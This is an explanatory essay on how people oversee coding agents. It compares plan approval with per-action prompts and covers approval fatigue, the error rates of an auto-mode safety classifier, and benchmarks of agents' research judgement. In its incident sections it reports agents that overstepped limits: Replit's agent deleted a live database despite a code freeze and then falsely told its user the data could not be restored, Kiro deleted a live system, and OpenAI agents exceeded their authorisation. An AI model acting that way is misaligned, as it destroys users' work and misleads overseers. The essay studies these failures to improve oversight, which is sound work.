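A programmer can read a coding agent's proposed approach and send it back before any work starts, whereas a robotaxi's rider never gets to compare routes. Many coding agents also ask permission for individual actions, such as running a command. The two kinds of approval catch different mistakes, although people often treat them as one safeguard.

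### From a request to finished code

The language model inside a coding agent reads the request, then uses a tool to search files, edit them or run a command. It reads the result, decides what to do next, and continues this way until it has finished or needs a person. If someone asks it to move a project's automated tests to a new service, it finds the files that mention the old one, chooses an approach, splits the work into steps, makes the edits and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error and tries again.

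*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan before changing anything. The plan has seven parts: the goal, the context, the files to change, the files to create, the steps, the checks and the risks. The user approves the plan or returns it with comments.

This way of working is new. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, added its plan mode only in October 2025. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 open-source projects and found 85 saved plans in ten of them, with 66 in a single project. The plans averaged 876 words and mostly covered steps, files and tests. None was mainly about clarifying what the user wanted or exploring alternative designs. Developers may settle those questions in conversation first, and most never save their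 plans, so the sample is narrow.

A person can step in at five points.

| When | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Before the work | Which folders, commands and data the agent may use |
| Plan approval | Whether the approach is right |
| Approval prompt | Whether one action may go ahead |
| During the work | Whether to interrupt and redirect the agent |
| Afterwards | Whether to keep the result |

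For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69 percent interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, 52 percent checked the result at the end, and 51 percent set limits in advance.

### Harmless actions, wrong approach

Suppose the online shop with the slow order page sells second-hand goods, so it has only one of each item. The owner asks a coding agent to make the page faster. The agent decides to store a copy of the page and refresh it every ten minutes, and it asks permission for each action.

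| The agent asks to | Worst likely result | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order page's code | None | Allow |
| Time the page on a test copy of the shop | None | Allow |
| Create a file that stores the page's contents | An unneeded file | Allow |
| Edit the page to use the stored contents | An edit that version control can undo | Allow |
| Run the tests | None | Allow |

The owner is right to allow all five. The tests pass, the page loads quickly, and the owner publishes it. But after someone buys an item, the page goes on offering it until the next refresh, which is five minutes away on average. If the shop sells 200 items a day, and another customer pays for the same item during that time in one case out of 20,

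200 × 1/20 = 10 items sold twice every day

Reading the prompts more carefully would not have helped, because none of the actions was wrong in itself. The problem was the approach, which would have worked for a shop with plenty of stock. The owner could have rejected it in seconds after reading that stock figures might be ten minutes old. If the plan had listed only steps, files and tests, the owner would have had to work out the possible delay.

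A person who approves only the plan, by contrast, can miss errors in the commands that carry it out. A sensible plan may include a step to clear out old test data, and the agent may then write a command that deletes live data. Someone has to check the command itself to catch that.

Rejecting an action also doesn't rule out the approach behind it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who rejected several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

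### How much people let the agent do

Some of the most detailed usage records come from Anthropic, an AI company that makes the Claude models and sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic earns money when people use the agent more, so it has an interest in how they see the agent's independence. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions. The paper defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

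| Measure | Starting point | Later point |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, among users with under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

"Longest" here means the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so the growth was in rare, ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

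Anthropic's explanation for the first two rows is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a turn with more actions gives the user more chances to interrupt. In a later Anthropic study, each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by as much,

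new users: 5 interruptions / 500 actions = 1.0%

experienced users: 9 interruptions / 1,200 actions = 0.75%

Expertise at a task differs from experience with the tool, so this only shows that more interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean closer supervision. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason, in 35 percent of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, returning a strategic decision to the user. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. The counts don't show whether Claude stopped at the right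 moments.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at about 400,000 sessions with Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. When Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with 8 when the user kept control of execution.

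These shares are consistent with people choosing the route and the agent following it. But every decision is weighted equally, regardless of its importance, so the 30 percent of planning decisions that Claude made could include the most important one.

### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

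Better evidence comes from a coding study for which Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 testers. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do better. But the low stakes don't explain why refusals became less common later in the session, a pattern that fatigue would produce.

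A third of those who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many people turn permission prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with them off.

In auto mode, a model called a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check, but most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go to the classifier. A fast filter clears most of them, and the classifier examines the rest more slowly.

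The classifier checks what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks actions that destroy data, send private information outside, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in version control) does not clearly authorise deleting branches from a shared server. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

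Anthropic has published several error rates.

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

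The 17 percent represents nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

On the testers' commands, auto mode did far better than the testers themselves. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their approval would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, a small gain for asking someone to answer every prompt.

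Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

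The programmer Simon Willison responded to the announcement in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but objected that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against such attacks, and none of the firm's 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

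His preference makes sense because limited access still protects the user when the classifier is wrong. But an agent often needs some of the access that those limits would remove to do its job. Neither limited access nor auto mode would have helped the second-hand shop, since every action there was harmless and served the owner's request.

### Approving a flawed plan

The best-known experiment on plan approval used everyday errands instead of programming. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked in a simulation with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model. For each of six tasks, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the steps.

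Three of the plans were flawed. The table shows how many people trusted each plan to lead to a correct result when they could not edit it, and the quality of the plans on a scale from 1 to 5. Ranges cover two groups.

| Task | Trusted the unedited plan | Original quality | Average quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 80–89% | 2 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Repay a credit card | 79–89% | 3 | 2.9 |
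| Book a television repair | 90–97% | 3 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 94–97% | 5 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 84–87% | 5 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 5 | 4.6–4.7 |

People trusted the flawed plans about as much as the good ones. This was more reasonable than it looks in the credit card task, because the agent usually completed it correctly despite the flaw. In the currency exchange task, the plan put both exchanges in one step and the agent carried out only one, so it never succeeded unless people could edit the plan. When they could, the success rate was between 10 and 13 percent, so most people who could have fixed the plan did not.

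Editing made the good plans slightly worse. They already had the top score, so edits couldn't improve them, but editing did real harm in the alarm task, where it also led to fewer correct results. In the Japan trip task, the plan was right, but the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Letting people correct the steps raised the success rate from at most 6 percent to over 20 percent. Taking part in both planning and execution required more mental effort.

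These results suggest that people may approve a plan without checking it. They are less informative about programmers, because the participants were online workers who used an unfamiliar plan format and earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. Programmers usually know their own project and have to deal with the consequences.

Claude Code's records give some sign that programmers look harder at plans. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented and only 3 percent of its permission requests. But a plan contains many choices, and disagreeing with one may be enough to reject it. If a plan has 16 choices and a user objects to each with the same 3 percent probability,

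1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

The gap could therefore arise even if nobody reads plans more carefully, and the figures don't show whether people reject the plans they should. Even so, objecting to a plan can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

### How professionals divide planning from coding

Experienced developers often write the plan themselves. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them work with agents and surveyed 99 others. The tasks of 11 of the 13 observed developers involved design, while the other two were only debugging. Of those 11, eight wrote their own plans, two revised the agent's drafts, and one asked the agent to polish a plan he had written.

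The developers followed the coding more closely when they knew the field. Nine working in their own field reviewed every change. Three working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead the coding, though they watched its decisions and sometimes refused to let it install extra software. Plan approval may matter most to developers doing unfamiliar work, but they are also less likely to spot a bad plan.

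Developers have found ways to make plans easier to check. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) gives tricky specifications to a second model, which "surprisingly often" improves them. Others, in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), have several agents draft a plan and look for weak assumptions where the drafts disagree. They also refer back to the plan at each step, because agents can lose track of the original direction. These are developers' own accounts, not measurements. A second model can flag a missing step, but it may well approve the ten-minute copy too if nobody has specified that the shop has only one of each item.

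The newest survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found the same concern with the agent's approach among 203 developers who responded in August and September 2026. They most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent stepped in over a risky command. Developers were also least likely to give agents a lot of independence in planning (34 percent, compared with 53 percent in testing).

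Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not statistically significantly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. Developers who gave agents more independence in planning also tended to approve actions less carefully, so oversight of plans and of actions may be weak in the same people. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

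### What approval to require

Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action. Its February study argues that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company benefits if customers accept this, since fewer interruptions let the agent run longer. It reports that auto mode users at business customers produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project). But the tester experiment and the common habit of switching off approval prompts both support its argument.

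Someone can oppose a prompt for every action and still support prompts for a few important ones. In the February study, only 0.8 percent of actions by agents on Anthropic's public programming interface appeared irreversible. If Claude Code's actions were similar, prompting only for those that appear irreversible would give users far fewer prompts to read and more reason to read them.

The argument for having users approve the plan is that they know things the agent doesn't, such as what the shop sells, and can apply that knowledge once, before the work, instead of dozens of times during it. Some products already work this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that the coding agent Devin asks users to approve the plan instead of each step. It also reports that prompts to approve single commands usually give users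 the least information, often just the raw command on one line.

There is some evidence against relying on early decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. But most of these rules told the agent to ask for approval, and participants approved most of the overreach when it did. The result therefore casts as much doubt on approval prompts as on planning ahead.

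A plan can also go out of date, because the agent learns about the code as it works. If it finds that the stored copy won't work and starts reorganising the database, the owner's approval no longer covers what it is doing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to check in before departing from the plan, compared with 34 percent of the other developers.

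A sensible arrangement would require plan approval where a wrong approach would be hard to undo, require it again if the approach changes, and let a model screen ordinary actions. Requiring it for everything would bring back approval fatigue, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Anthropic's objection to mandating specific ways of working would also apply to a legal requirement for plan approval, and the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify one. None of these studies gave professional developers a faulty plan for their own code and counted how many noticed. The tester experiment could be adapted to test this by replacing the dangerous command with a bad plan.

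## Software agents that chose badly, and tests of how well they choose

The second-hand shop was an invented case of an agent causing harm by the approach it chose. Two real cases occurred in 2025. In July, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its user had forbidden all changes. In December, according to press reports, Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a running system to rebuild it. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often agents choose badly, so researchers have also begun testing agents' choices against those of experts.

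### A database deleted during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for people starting software companies. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a web service whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. He was building an app to search business contacts. The app and its database were both inside Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post quoting a press report.

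On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Register, reports that he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent's instructions required it to show all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025).

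A freeze is a strategic decision to leave everything alone for now. Any command that changed the database was therefore wrong, however competently the agent carried it out. In messages Lemkin posted, the agent blamed the deletion on panic. That is weak evidence of the real cause, because a language model writes such messages to fit the conversation, and here it was answering an angry user who had asked what it had done.

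The agent had permission to change the live database, and the freeze was only a sentence in a conversation. Nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin was the only person who could have refused the change, but the agent did not ask him. He had some warning. In a post quoted by Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion.

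The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could undo the damage, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback function that restores a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and could restore a project with one click, and Lemkin got his data back. The false answer delayed his decision about what to do but did no lasting harm, because the backups were still there. If Replit had overwritten them every night, a day's delay could have made the loss permanent.

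*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025) describes the data loss as permanent. The entry is partly machine-written and comes from the same incident monitor whose account of the Denver landing was wrong.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit announced that it would separate the development database from the live one and make rollback safer. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could discuss an approach with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it protects the live data whatever the agent decides, while a planning mode only helps users who remember to switch it on.

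Letting this agent change live data was premature, because it did not reliably follow restrictions and Lemkin could not catch an action it never announced. Replit could have known the risk, since programmers have kept development and live databases separate for decades to stop people from making the same mistake. Lemkin could have kept a copy of his data elsewhere, but some of Replit's customers have never programmed and have no reason to know to do this.

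### The system that Kiro reportedly deleted

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use the company's coding agent, Kiro, on their own systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that some of them had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December to fix a problem. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, meaning the servers and settings it ran on. This caused a 13-hour interruption, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*.

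Deleting and recreating an environment is often a good way to fix a test system, because it clears out whatever has gone wrong and nobody else is using the system. On a live system, it leaves customers without the service until the new environment works. Whether the approach is right can therefore depend on a fact that may not appear in the code, as with the number of items the second-hand shop had in stock.

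In its public reply, Amazon rejects this account of the cause and attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The Stack reports that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

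Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The broad permissions explain how the deletion could take effect, but not why Kiro chose it. An engineer with too many permissions usually does no damage because it would not occur to them to delete a live service, so an agent that considers this option makes the same permissions more dangerous. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, Amazon would have to compare

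harmful changes made with agents / all changes made with agents

with the same rate for changes made by hand. It presumably has the records to do this but does not appear to have published either rate.

It is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the deletion. Kiro may have asked for authorisation and an engineer approved the plan, perhaps after a quick look, or someone may have turned off the requests, so that nobody had the chance to intervene. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". An earlier warning to colleagues would be good evidence of a premature handover, but this remark was anonymous and made afterwards, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

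The employee spoke of two outages. Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS, while The Decoder quotes a narrower statement that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if only Amazon's staff used whatever failed.

The service came back after 13 hours, and Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. The rule is sensible, but The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a reviewer or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as a person's. The rule would be more likely to catch a bad approach if the reviewer saw the agent's plan, which in this case was to delete and recreate the environment. A reviewer who sees only an access request can judge whether the engineer is entitled to access, but not what the agent is likely to do with it.

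### What companies leave out when they report their own incidents

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to do more than the user had authorised. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It deserves credit for publishing this, because outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise.

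A company that reports its own incidents chooses which ones to publish and how much to say about them. After a serious airline accident, international rules require a state authority to investigate. It can examine the recorders and publish its findings even if they embarrass the airline. The Cali investigators could also examine the navigation software and database, which came from other companies.

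Much less is public about Kiro. TechRadar reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, so the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. The AI Incident Database entry for the outage consists of press articles and Amazon's reply. These sources don't include the instruction the engineer typed, the other fixes Kiro considered, or what appeared on the engineer's screen before the deletion. An investigator would want all three to tell whether Kiro lacked information, whether the engineer could have caught the error, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

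Near misses are even less likely to become public. If an engineer rejects an agent's plan to delete a live system, nothing breaks, so newspapers have nothing to report. Yet a count of such plans would be a much better measure of how often an agent chooses badly than a few outages are. A rise in published incidents is also hard to interpret, because agents may be behaving worse or companies may have become more open.

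Aviation also relies on voluntary reports, including those in the FAA-sponsored study of flight path management. But American pilots send them to NASA, which neither employs nor regulates them, in exchange for some protection from penalties. Staff at a coding company have no equivalent. Accident investigations also have limits. At Cali, for example, nobody could establish which pilot typed the R. Someone investigating a coding agent would often start with better evidence, because the agent's log normally includes every command it ran.

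### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

Tests can measure how well agents choose, which incidents can't, because everyone gets the same problem and the testers record the bad choices along with the good ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one kind of strategic choice, how to choose the next experiment. Researchers call good judgement about such choices research taste. That skill also includes picking a problem worth working on, but *TasteVal* didn't test this because the problem was already set.

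The test has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI model under test acts as the "Researcher". It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, the "Coder", writes the code and runs it. Every Researcher, human or AI, uses the same Coder, which isn't told which kind it is working for. The Researcher reads the results and proposes the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, or until 120 hours have passed. The test therefore separates choosing experiments from carrying them out, much as a captain may choose a route that the autopilot flies.

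Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed

for the same score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes lower, the comparison uses the model's final score and asks how soon the expert got there.

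| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

The experts matched the final score of o1, an older OpenAI model, using 7 percent as much processor time. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks, so their scores come from the other seven. Among leading models, efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

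The 2.3 is an average over tasks, and multipliers for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn use the geometric mean, which works as follows for a model that is ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another:

√(10 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2

The average therefore doesn't rule out that Opus 5.5 did worse than the expert on some tasks. But the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because it sets their average over up to six runs against a person's best attempt. The models were also much cheaper. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including pay.

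Models are improving more slowly when judged by the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reach them. That quality has doubled about every 14.6 months.

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely gave up on an idea partway through.

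Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. They found many combinations of known methods and some substantial changes to them, but no wholly new components. The human experts' submissions had no wholly new components either, so this finding does not distinguish the models from people working within the same limits.

People usually make strategic decisions before trying the alternatives, so it helps to predict how each will turn out. In another part of the study, models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results, and predicted the scores. A simple baseline is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that baseline's error and the unavoidable error from random variation. They can therefore rule out some poor approaches in advance, but they still have to test many others.

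### Real work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gave models some of its own work. The first round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe marking the output against a list of points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

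The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met mostly the easier points.

In a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, while Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

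An average of 82 percent with no task passed is less strange than it looks. Suppose Epoch marks each task on 10 points and a model meets each point with 82 percent probability, independently of the others. Then

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14%

of tasks would pass on every point. With so few tasks, passing none would not be surprising. The standard is still a reasonable one for deciding on a handover, because a person who has to find the remaining mistakes must check the whole piece.

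The agents often erred in their approach. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. In October the models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could run. In November they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own plan may not help much.

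Epoch's staff, who wrote the marking points and graded the work, had an interest in whether AI could do their jobs. But they were also well placed to know what the work required, and they have let AI take over work it does well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Why the two results can both be true

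TasteVal gives the Researcher a score after each submission. A poor idea uses some processor time, but the Researcher can see from the score that it was poor and try another. Epoch's tasks have no such score. A model has to decide for itself which question to investigate, what a reader needs to know and whether its first attempt was good enough.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one in five of a model's ideas is good, compared with one in two of an expert's. If each can try ten ideas and a reliable score identifies the best one, the chances of ending up with a good idea are

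model: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

expert: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

If both have to go with their first idea, the chances are 20 percent and 50 percent. The expert's better judgement matters little when people can test ten ideas, but a great deal when they can't test any. A model that tests ideas faster could therefore do better in the first situation and much worse in the second.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this directly. They made harder versions of four tasks, in which the models could no longer see their scores or find out exactly how the testers calculated them. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, both falls are in the direction that Epoch's findings would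 suggest.

The studies also found a shared weakness in interpreting results. Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether an improvement was due to chance, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery. A clear score can hide this weakness, because a model can keep an idea that worked even if it misunderstands why.

Failed attempts also have to do little harm, which was not the case for Kiro. The outcome of Kiro's approach was measurable, since anyone can check whether a live service is running, but customers were without the service while the engineers found out that the approach had failed. A bad choice in TasteVal normally wastes at most a few hours of processor time. A high score there is good evidence that a model finds effective approaches, but it shows little about whether the model would avoid a destructive one on a live system.

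Giving a model more time to think before it acts might help in both settings. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 continue reasoning between experiments, and it began to write down predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. With the added reasoning, the model was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version and cost 53 percent more, but the likely range for the efficiency ratio was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

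### Choosing between proposals, and knowing when to ask

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a choice that TasteVal leaves out. An answer counts as correct if it matches the preference of experienced researchers. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences in 60 percent of 92 comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Anthropic estimated that other human researchers would match them 77 percent of the time.

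With 92 comparisons, the margin of error on the model's result is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 10 percentage points

so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance, and it probably did worse than the researchers. More reasoning seemed to help, because it scored only 48 percent on its lowest setting.

But nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The researchers' preferences are a reasonable substitute for that result, but they don't prove it. At first, their scores agreed with other researchers' only 53 percent of the time. Agreement improved after they discussed their reasons and Anthropic dropped the comparisons they felt unsure about. The benchmark therefore covers the clearer cases, while a developer deciding whether to reorganise a database may face a choice on which good engineers would disagree.

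An agent that can't tell which approach is better can ask the user. Anthropic's usage records show that Claude Code often asks questions, but not whether it asks them at the right moments. In a more controlled test in 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from descriptions of real software problems and gave agents a simulated user who knew them. Agents solved more of the problems when they asked for the missing information, but the models had trouble telling an incomplete request from a complete one. Newer models may be better at this.

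Noticing that something is missing is probably the harder part. The shop owner's request for a faster page looks complete, so before an agent could ask how much stock the shop has, it would have to see that its approach depends on the answer.

A test of this skill should also count needless questions. An agent that asked about everything would find every missing detail but also bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic built auto mode to reduce.
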